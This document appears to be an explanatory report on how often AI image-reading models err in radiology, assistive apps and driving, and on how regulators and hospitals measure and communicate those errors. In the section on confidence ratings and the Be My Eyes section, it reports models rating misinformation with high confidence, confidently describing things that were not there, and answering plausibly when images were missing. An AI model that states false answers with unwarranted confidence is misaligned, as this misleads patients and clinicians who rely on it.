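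Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct answer, which limits what review can achieve. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, an older language model. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to use much of what the model could have provided. The trial did not establish why, and poor prompting may be as much to blame as distrust of its answers. The trial also included only six cases and no images.

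### What might help

Telling people to be careful is not enough, and training may not be either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites evidence that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when they knew the system was unreliable. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions from a language model with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unmodified suggestions. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

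Having the radiologist read the scan before seeing the model's output is a more promising remedy, because it gives them an opinion to compare with the draft. The evidence for it is mostly indirect. The Northwell study shows how many more aneurysms a second look might find, but its radiologists never had to decide whether to believe an alert. Reading first also reduces the time saved. a2z Radiology AI (2026), whose CT drafting system has European certification but is not on sale in the United States, states that the physician independently reviews the complete imaging study. If radiologists do this, the draft saves them writing time but little reading time. A hospital that buys such a system to handle far more scans per radiologist may be relying on them to skip the review.

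A statement should be quicker to check if the model marks the part of the image it is based on. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites earlier work showing that automation bias grows as verification becomes more complex. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped in mammography and colonoscopy partly because doctors can inspect the spot it marks. But the aneurysm readers also saw marks on the images, and false marks still misled the less experienced readers. Marks also can't show what the model missed, and they may draw attention away from the rest of the image. A persuasive written explanation can increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

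A hospital can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in some drafts, as Gertz and colleagues did. Software must remove any planted error the reviewer misses before the report reaches the treating doctor. The errors should resemble the model's real ones, including omissions, since a high catch rate for misspelled words would be falsely reassuring. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 80%, with a confidence interval of about 62% to 98%, so the results are more useful for judging the review process as a whole than for ranking individual radiologists. Reviewers who know about the test may become more alert. That would improve safety, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the testing continues.

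There is a clear reason to limit workload, though the evidence is again indirect. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, and that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle errors with clinical consequences. At the Northwestern pace of 160 seconds per report, 100 reports take about four and a half hours. If a hospital raised the quota to 300, radiologists would have less than 100 seconds for each report in an eight-hour day. A review at that speed may add little, whatever the law requires of the person who signs. Mosaic says it monitors how long radiologists take to sign and how often they keep or change the drafted findings, which could reveal this problem early.

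Software can also do some of the checking. In the test with planted errors, GPT-4 caught 82.7% of them, about as many as the attending radiologists and residents. It took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human reader took 25.1 seconds. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* also describes a tool that checks for left-right mix-ups. Its accuracy was 97.4% with the text alone and 98.3% with the image as well. A different model should do the checking, because the one that wrote the draft would probably miss the same errors.

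Reviewers who see one case at a time are also unlikely to notice that a model performs poorly overall. Sánchez gives the example of a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that 88% of its alerts were false. The system used patient records rather than images, but a radiologist who edits drafts one at a time has the same limited view. Someone therefore has to compare a large sample of drafts with later diagnoses.

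### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Human review works only as long as the reviewers can do the task themselves. The main evidence that AI may erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% of those they did without the detector in the three months after.

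The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop. It also can't show whether the effect lasts, or whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention when the AI was off. Detection with AI may still be much better than it was before AI was introduced. In a separate trial, a similar detector raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

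Radiologists who mostly edit a model's draft reports may gradually catch fewer of its errors. Trainees may be at greater risk, since they could start editing before they have learned to read an image alone. A hospital can check for such a decline by having radiologists report a random sample of scans without drafts throughout the year. The sample also gives a current unaided error rate, but if the radiologists' skills are declining, the model will look better each year when compared with this rate alone. The hospital should therefore also keep the unaided rate it measured before introducing the model.

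## How much error consumer, medical and safety-critical uses allow

How much error a use can tolerate depends on how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone can undo it, how much time there is to step in, and whether the user can tell that something is wrong. A radiologist who edits a report drafted by a vision-language model has the scan, the training to read it and usually a few minutes to check. Other users have less to check with, and some have almost no time.

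| | Searching personal photos | Drafting a radiology report | Steering a vehicle or robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a mistake | A holiday picture is missing from the results | The draft omits a collapsed lung | The model mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Yes, by searching again | Sometimes, if someone finds the omission early | Often not |
| Time to step in | Unlimited | Minutes to hours | A second or two |
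| Can the user check? | Yes, by looking at the photos | Yes, with training and effort | Only by watching the road constantly |

A rough calculation combines these points. Let a be the highest acceptable chance of harm per use, c the share of mistakes that somebody corrects in time, and s the share of uncorrected mistakes that cause harm. The highest tolerable error rate is then

a / (s × (1 − c)).

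These values depend on the task, so the same product can be good enough for one job and dangerous in another. Someone might use a phone's photo search to find last autumn's mushroom pictures, then ask the same model whether one of the mushrooms is edible. The model may be equally accurate at both tasks, but a wrong answer about edibility could lead the person to eat a mushroom that destroys their liver, and only an expert would notice the mistake. The tolerance for steering errors also depends on the task. Bumping into furniture is acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a forklift truck.

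### Users who can't see the image

Be My Eyes, a service that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video call, added an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The user takes a photo, gets a description and can ask questions about it.

Suppose such a user accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury per photo. When the app describes a room, perhaps one uncorrected mistake in 5,000 leads to an injury, and the user corrects 80% of mistakes by touch or hearing, so the tolerable error rate is 25%. When the app reads a medicine label, one uncorrected mistake in 50 might cause harm, and the user might correct only 10% of mistakes, so the tolerable error rate falls to about 0.06%, or one label in 1,800. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the tolerable error rate can differ between tasks for the same user and app.

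OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) says that Be My Eyes warned its users not to rely on the assistant for reading prescriptions, checking ingredient lists for allergens or crossing the street. One tester reported that the assistant had very confidently described an item that wasn't on the menu.

The warning covers tasks where mistakes do the most harm, but blind people also badly need help with these tasks. Someone alone with two similar boxes of pills may use the app anyway if the alternative is to guess. Be My Eyes also lets users switch to a volunteer, which is a better safeguard than the warning because it gives them another way to read the label. EU law requires the name of a medicine in braille on the box, so users can check the name, but not the expiry date, by touch.

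In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues found that blind people placed a lot of trust in automatic captions. When a caption didn't fit its post, they tended to imagine details that would explain the mismatch. That captioning software is long out of date, but a fluent wrong answer from a newer model gives users no more reason to doubt it.

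Blind users develop ways of checking their apps' results. The 26 blind people studied in *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) experimented with their apps, relied on non-visual skills, compared results from several devices and chose when to ask a sighted person. Touch works well for checking the layout of a room, but a second app might misread a blurred label in the same way as the first.

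### The FDA's two axes of risk

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can be sold in the United States, is considering a scheme that also ranks software by task. The agency described it in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA says it is not proposing any policy change. It applies only to software that legally counts as a medical device.

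Risk rises along two axes. The first is what the software does and how independently it does it. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four positions on this axis. The software can give information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for future heart trouble; direct the user towards an action, such as going to an emergency department; act under a clinician's supervision; or act alone. The second axis is how severe the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

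The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA ranks suggesting hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash low. The FDA ranks advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care, or on how to adjust a daily insulin dose, high even though the software only provides information. It ranks software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed strep throat below software that starts treatment with a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke.

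The FDA treats an output as more directive the more specific and personal it is, even if it avoids words like "should". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the output any less directive. Because a conversation can drift from general information to instructions, the agency is considering the risk over a realistic exchange. For software that decides how urgently a patient needs care, it counts the harm from overestimating urgency as well as underestimating it. Sending everyone to the emergency department would avoid missed heart attacks but cause unnecessary treatment and anxiety.

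Software for patients may rank as higher-risk than software for professionals because patients are less able to judge whether an output is reliable. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA raises a similar question about generalists who use a tool in place of specialists. In report drafting, for example, a family doctor may have to trust a draft that a chest radiologist could check against the X-ray.

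The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to ranking patient-facing software higher by default. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a tool that collects points to raise at a future appointment is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That is true, and the FDA's consequences axis can already reflect it. But the Chamber also wants the ranking to take account of any qualified person who reviews an output before it has an effect. Many patient-facing tools have no such reviewer, so they would often rank higher under the Chamber's own test.

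The Chamber supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence it would expect for each part of the grid. Neither axis measures how often the software is wrong, so a company would have to establish that by testing.

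### Testing the product that people will use

The FDA proposes to evaluate the finished device as people will use it, rather than the general model inside it. This makes sense because the prompt, output format and surrounding software can all change a model's error rate. For instance, a fixed output format suppressed most of one Claude model's warnings about noisy brain scans.

The agency compares the process to the training of doctors, who sit exams and then practise under supervision. Benchmarking, a large set of tests outside the clinic, corresponds to the exams. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the device's maker and the FDA would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. They include repeating runs, rewording questions and reordering inputs, all of which can change a model's answers. Both false confidence and refusing too often count as safety failures. None of the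 ten is a test with the image withheld, probably because the list also has to serve text-only devices. Companies that make image-reading devices should add such a test.

The grader of a device's answers should be independent of both the device's seller and the developer of the underlying model, and the FDA would apply this to a language model used as the grader. Where no single answer is correct, the agency suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel or with a median clinician. A device that matches the median clinician would be worse than the staff at some hospitals but better than what a clinic with no radiologist can manage on its own.

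Benchmarks can't fully predict performance in real use, so the FDA adds what it calls clinical confirmation. The table describes the five methods of clinical confirmation, from least to most rigorous in Innolitics' ranking, and the main limitation of each for a system that drafts radiology reports.

| Method | What happens | Limitation for report drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes data from past patients | Old scans may differ from current ones |
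| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a live hospital, but staff don't see its outputs | Nobody edits the drafts |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Of little use for reading scans |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the outputs for real cases | Judges disagree, and may miss the same findings |
| Prospective study | Staff use the device for new patients, sometimes with random assignment | Slow and expensive, and often too small to detect rare errors |

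The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study. The Northwestern team's test of collapsed-lung alerts was in effect a shadow deployment, because no doctor received the alerts.

A shadow deployment can't measure automation bias, because staff don't see the outputs. A company that claims its drafts make finished reports more accurate should therefore have to test that claim with radiologists who see the drafts.

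### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before release

A device can also change after it goes on sale, sometimes because another company updates the model inside it. According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change. The FDA also asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release.

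Innolitics argues that monitoring a device after release could make up for having less evidence beforehand. A pre-release study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers the patients who actually use the device and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. These are good reasons to monitor devices, but they don't establish that a device with less evidence behind it is safe enough to release. Innolitics also has an interest in the outcome, since it helps companies build such devices and apply for clearance.

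People outside the industry can support monitoring without supporting the trade. In MedTech Dive, an industry publication, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomes the focus on monitoring because she thinks current standards are too loose. She also says vendors don't always keep their products working well.

Adrienne Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, doubts that the FDA will in practice accept weaker evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), she writes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She adds that the FDA may need new legal powers to require the monitoring. If it accepted weaker evidence without those powers, patients would bear the extra risk without the promised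 protection.

Monitoring also takes time to detect problems. Suppose an update raises the share of drafts with a serious error from 1% to 2%, and clinicians review 100 random drafts a day. They would need about 800 drafts, or about eight days, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Models from Cognita, a subsidiary of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, draft reports for more than 37,000 exams a day on average, according to Mosaic's *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*. At that volume, the update would add about 3,000 drafts with a serious error in eight days. Radiologists would catch some of them, and more reviewers would shorten the delay.

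The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they overlook the same small tumours as the model, the hospital learns of the mistakes only when patients become ill, perhaps a year later. The trade is therefore most reasonable for devices whose errors are found quickly and do little lasting harm, such as software that tells a doctor to repeat a blurred X-ray. It is a bad choice for software that clears cancer screening scans on its own.

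The FDA is also paying for research into faster review. Cognita Imaging received a $1.29 million contract to test whether several language models, acting as a jury, can evaluate reports from about a million exams. Radiologists will examine the important disagreements and decide whether the draft, the jury or the original report was wrong. A sample that large can include rare diseases that a study of a few hundred cases would miss. But Cognita also develops report-drafting models, so somebody else should validate the jury before the FDA uses it to judge Cognita's products.

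The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, wants to turn the responses into formal guidance. That could take years. Covington notes that the FDA's main guidance documents on AI devices came several years after its 2019 discussion paper on them.

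### Which products have clearance

Three systems that draft radiology reports have received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation: Cognita's chest X-ray model in March 2026, Aidoc's First Read in June and Harrison.ai's software in November. The designation gives a company faster and closer contact with the agency during development and review. It doesn't mean the FDA has cleared or approved the product for sale.

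*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's announcement of 27 November, describes the software as investigational and not cleared. It also reports that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. That figure includes recent devices still in development, so it understates a Breakthrough device's eventual chance of authorisation.

Harrison.ai reports that its drafts reduced reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In a separate internal test, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. Like Mosaic's detection rate, this figure does not count the drafts' false findings and omissions.

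An official spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. Innolitics disagrees, citing UpDoc, a language-model tool that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The dispute may be about definitions, because Innolitics itself describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed medical protocol. UpDoc follows up with patients between visits and doesn't draft radiology reports, so it isn't a precedent for the three systems.

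Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports that DeepHealth received clearance for chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The clearance covers help with detecting and locating abnormalities, not writing reports. A company could use the same model in products for both tasks and still need separate evidence for each.

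Hospitals already use these models without clearance. Radiologists use Cognita's drafts for patients under a research protocol, which is how the models reached 37,000 exams a day. Through a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA already makes a version of the trade it is asking about, exempting companies that join from the usual authorisation while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive gives the example of Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides therapy by phone.

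### What European law requires

In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced that its CT software, which supports report drafting, had received European Union certification as a Class IIb device, the second-highest of four risk classes. The software can detect 182 findings, and a hospital's reporting system can turn the list of those it finds in a scan into draft text. The company evaluated each finding separately against criteria it had set in advance, so an average could not hide a weak result.

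Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. These powers help only if the reviewer notices the error, so they do little about omissions.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life, and providers must state that accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum figure, which is sensible because the tolerable error rate varies so much between tasks. A hospital should still ask for sensitivity and specificity separately before it buys a system.

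The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The later date should apply to most medical devices. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate laws on vehicle approval.

### Failure rates for machines that move

Engineers who design safety systems usually measure failures per hour of operation. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. The table gives each level's limit on failures per hour for systems that operate continuously or that people call on often.

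| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The required safety level depends on the hazard. ISO 26262, which adapts the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 for road vehicles, ranks each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm. A steering fault therefore has to be much rarer than a rear wiper fault.

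Failures per hour depend on how errors are spread over time as well as on accuracy per image. Suppose a car's camera supplies ten images a second and a model interprets 99.9% of them correctly. The model then gets 36 of the 36,000 images in an hour wrong. If these are single images scattered through the hour, the software can correct each mistake from the next image, a tenth of a second later. If they are consecutive, the car travels for 3.6 seconds, or 50 metres at 50 km/h, with a wrong picture of the road.

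The hourly limits in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, such as a broken sensor, whose rates engineers can estimate from the parts. The standard deals with design and software faults mainly through rules for development and testing. A model can misread a pedestrian in a carnival costume without any part being broken, and nobody can calculate from its components how often this will happen.

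That leaves road testing, which takes longer the rarer failures are. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour would take 30 million hours without such a failure, or about 3,400 years of continuous driving by a single car.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

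Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer. Estimating it to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error on a count of k events is roughly 1.96 / √k. At human drivers' death rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years to drive.

Rates of less serious outcomes can be tested with fewer miles of driving because those outcomes happen more often. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches the human rate for reported injuries. But a system can have few minor collisions and still make a rare mistake that kills someone, so a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths. A software update can also change the failure rate, so miles driven before the update are weaker evidence.

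Tests of vision-language models in driving are far smaller than this. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models questions about 19,200 images of road scenes, some clean and some degraded, and also tested them with text alone. When the image was damaged or missing, the models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or hints in the question, much as they do with chest X-rays.

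The 19,200 images would equal 32 minutes of driving at ten images a second. The researchers chose varied scenes, so the test contains more information than half an hour on one road. A perfect score would still be very weak evidence about a failure that should happen less than once in a thousand years. The models also answered questions instead of controlling a car, so the results can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

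### Independent safeguards

A machine can still use a model with a high error rate if a separate system prevents the dangerous mistakes. In a car, this might be an emergency brake that has its own radar and follows a simple rule, stopping the car whenever an object ahead is too close for the car's speed. The brake doesn't use the model's description of the scene, so it can work when that description is wrong.

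Suppose the model gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours and the brake fails to prevent harm in one case out of 10,000. If the two failures are independent, harm occurs at a rate of 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. Engineers would need three million hours of driving without harm to support that figure by driving alone. Testing the brake separately would take about 30,000 dangerous situations, many of which they can stage on a track or simulate, and the brake would have to work in every one.

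The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the model and the brake fail independently. If heavy snow causes 1% of the model's dangerous commands and also blinds the radar, the combined rate is at least 10⁻⁴ per hour, a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence. For the same reason, a second vision-language model that uses the same camera would be a poor safeguard. Engineers therefore need to test the brake in the conditions where the model fails, as well as on a random selection of roads.

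A brake also prevents only some kinds of harm. It can't help if the model steers into the path of a lorry coming from the side or stops the car on a railway crossing, and unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. Designers can limit the model to tasks where the safeguard covers its worst mistakes. For example, a model that recognises a school outing might suggest a slower speed while separate software steers. In a warehouse, a robot that moves at walking pace and stops when anyone crosses a light beam can rely on a far less accurate model than a car on a motorway can.

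## How to tell people how often a model is wrong

An emergency brake can protect against a model's errors even if nobody in the car understands the model. In medicine, the safeguard is usually a person, who needs to know how often the model is wrong and which of its answers to check.

### The overall error rate and the answer in hand

The invented collapsed-lung system is 94.9% accurate over 10,000 chest X-rays, but a doctor with one patient needs to know how likely this particular answer is to be wrong. Of the system's "yes" answers, 73% are wrong, compared with only 0.2% of its "no" answers. Someone who sees a "yes" and reads "94.9% accurate" as a 94.9% chance that the patient has a collapsed lung overestimates the chance by a factor of 3.5.

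A confidence score can separate cases more finely than "yes" and "no", but users need to know what it measures. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged X-rays of joints and then saw an AI's diagnosis with a number labelled "AI confidence". The number was not the probability that the diagnosis was correct, though many people would assume it was.

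Words can be just as unclear. Radiologists express doubt with phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumonia", and *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the meaning of such phrases varies with context. A model that learned to write from radiologists' reports will use the same phrases, so a hospital can't assume that "possible" in a draft means any particular probability.

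### What each reader needs

| Reader | Decision | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Purchaser | Whether to buy the system, and for which tasks | Misses and false alarms for each finding, beside the same figures for the hospital's current readers |
| Clinician | Whether to act on an answer or check it first | How often a "yes" and a "no" are wrong, and for which patients the system does worse |
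| Patient | What to do next | What this result means for someone like them, and who else will look at the image |
| Consumer | Whether to ask the model at all | Which tasks to avoid, and how to check an answer |

The purchaser needs the most detail, and a hospital can write the shorter versions from the purchaser's. A full statement contains:

- the task, and the kind of patients or images in the test;
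- the exact version of the model and the date of the test;
- the reference standard;
- misses and false alarms as counts, each with its total;
- the range that chance alone allows around those figures;
- the number of cases without an answer, and how the evaluators counted them;
- any groups for which the system does worse;
- the results of the people or system it would replace, on the same cases;
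- what the user should do after each kind of answer.

Some evidence supports naming the groups on which a model does poorly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier work in which people made better decisions about relying on an AI when they learned where and why it might fail. Generic explanations of the AI's reasoning helped them less.

### Rewriting "94.9% accurate"

A statement for clinicians about the invented system might read as follows. The counts come from the earlier example, and the version, hospitals and weak group are also invented.

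> We tested version 2.1 of the system in March 2026 on 10,000 chest X-rays of adults from two emergency departments. Two chest radiologists, using CT scans where available, found a collapsed lung in 200 patients. The system missed 20 of them. Allowing for chance, it may miss between 6 and 14 in every 100. It answered "yes" for 670 patients, of whom 490 did not have a collapsed lung. It answered every X-ray. It did worse on X-rays of patients lying down, missing 8 of 30 collapsed lungs. Our own radiologists missed 10 of the 200 and raised 98 false alarms. Clinicians should read the X-ray before opening the system's answer. After a "yes", they should look again, and should not insert a drain because of the answer alone. After a "no", they should not rule out a collapsed lung in a patient with sudden chest pain or breathlessness.

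The statement omits accuracy because a program that always answered "no" would have higher accuracy than the model. The statement also applies only where collapsed lungs are about as common as in the test. A ward where 20% of patients have a collapsed lung would need a separate version, because far more of the "yes" answers there would be correct.

Patients need to know what their own result means, so their statement depends on the answer:

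> **If the result is "yes":** A computer program has marked your X-ray as showing a possible collapsed lung. Out of 100 people with this result, about 27 have a collapsed lung and 73 do not. A doctor will look at your X-ray before deciding on any treatment. Tell a member of staff at once if your breathing gets harder. **If the result is "no":** Out of 1,000 people with this result, about 2 have a collapsed lung. A doctor will also look at your X-ray. If you get sudden chest pain or become short of breath, come back straight away, even though this result was "no".

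A hospital that tells patients a doctor will look at their X-rays has to make sure one does. If it lets the system clear X-rays without a doctor, it should tell patients that too.

Showing patients a model's own confidence instead of its error rate could give them less reason to ask a doctor about a wrong answer. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer patients' questions about written radiology reports and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a rating of 8 or higher to 61.5% of its answers that contained clinically significant misinformation, GPT-4o mini to 93.8% and Grok to 100%.

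### Whether showing confidence improves decisions

Clinicians are better placed to use a confidence score, and a few experiments have tested whether they do. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had 30 pharmacists compare photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images of the right drug. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with help from a task-specific image model. Half saw only whether the pill's colour, shape, imprint and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of the model's predicted probabilities. The model was normally 98.5% accurate, but the researchers picked cases so that its advice was wrong 21% of the time.

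The published rates imply these errors per 100 bottles, of which 24 contained the wrong drug:

| | Wrong drug approved | Right drug rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 4.5 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| With the model's advice | 2.3 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| With advice and probabilities | 1.2 | 5.7 | 6.9 |

The pharmacists who saw probabilities made more errors in total than those who saw only the advice, but they approved about half as many wrong drugs. On these figures, showing the probabilities is worthwhile if giving a patient the wrong drug is more than about twice as bad as rejecting a correct bottle, which it surely is. That threshold would be different in a real pharmacy, where wrong drugs are rarer and the model's advice is better. With only 15 pharmacists in each group, the difference between the groups may also be partly due to chance.

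Lester and colleagues put more weight on a different result. When the model wrongly approved a bottle, people still decided correctly 25 times out of 30 (83.3%) with the probabilities and 23 times out of 30 (76.7%) without them. With only two such bottles and a difference of two decisions, this is very weak evidence that showing probabilities protects people from bad advice.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports another test, in which five medical experts assessed the model's predictions on images of blood cells. The experts agreed with the model's wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, even though they could see an uncertainty score. The study had no group without scores, so it can't show whether the scores reduced this number. Some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty, so the score made them look more reliable.

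People may also fail to use an overall accuracy figure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered 37.0% of visual reasoning puzzles correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answers. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could have expected to do much better by copying its answers. Explanations of the AI's answers made participants more confident but no more accurate (48.8%).

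Experience with a system seems to influence people more than a displayed confidence score. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence affected what people believed about its answers, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. A hospital could therefore send radiologists a monthly list of the drafts they signed that later proved wrong. The list should also include correct drafts they changed, or they may learn to distrust every draft.

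### Counts and percentages

The two statements above use counts such as "20 of 200", which psychologists call natural frequencies. A doctor who reads that 180 of 670 patients with a "yes" had a collapsed lung only has to divide to find how likely a "yes" is to be correct, and can also see how many patients the figure comes from. Working out the same likelihood from 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity and 2% prevalence requires the formula for predictive value.

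Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, cite research that found that patients, journalists and physicians all misread health statistics, and that counts reduced some common errors, such as ignoring how rare a condition is. They then tested whether counts also help people use a model's confidence in its answer about a single image. Fifty people without medical training looked at 15 photographs of skin, three of which showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each gave an answer, saw the answer of a task-specific model that was right about 12 of the images, and could then change their own.

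The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw no confidence score, and the second saw the model's raw confidence as a percentage. The third saw a percentage corrected to match the model's actual accuracy more closely, and the fourth saw the corrected figure as a count out of 100 similar images. Only people who saw counts were more likely to switch to the model's answer when its confidence was higher.

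However, counts didn't stop people from following bad advice. The table shows what participants did when their first answer was right and the model's was wrong.

| Confidence display | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 8 of 18 |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 |
| Corrected percentage | 14 of 23 |
| Counts | 12 of 21 |

The differences could easily be due to chance, and the samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The model's confidence partly explains this result. It missed one melanoma with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of the participants had recognised it as cancer. Someone who followed the model more closely when it was confident would have been more likely to give up a correct answer about that image.

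The wording of the counts may also have limited their benefit. In one example, participants read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. But a model that gives an image a 72% chance of being benign would call all 100 such images benign and be right about 72 of them. "Of 100 images with this score, 72 are harmless and 28 are cancer" is simpler and correct. A hospital should test its wording on a few doctors and patients before using it, since a count can be as confusing as a percentage.

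### An error rate from one scan

Counts also make it harder to hide a tiny sample. In March 2026 the journal *Algorithms* published a test of five chatbots (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with a reported "20% rate of fundamental diagnostic error". All five were given the same single CT scan of the head, and the 20% was one chatbot, which mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for bleeding in the brain and placed the problem on the wrong side.

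The 20% therefore means that one model out of five misread the scan. If the five answers were independent trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 72%. Even that range only describes what share of models of this kind would misread this scan. It gives no information about other scans, because the study used only one.

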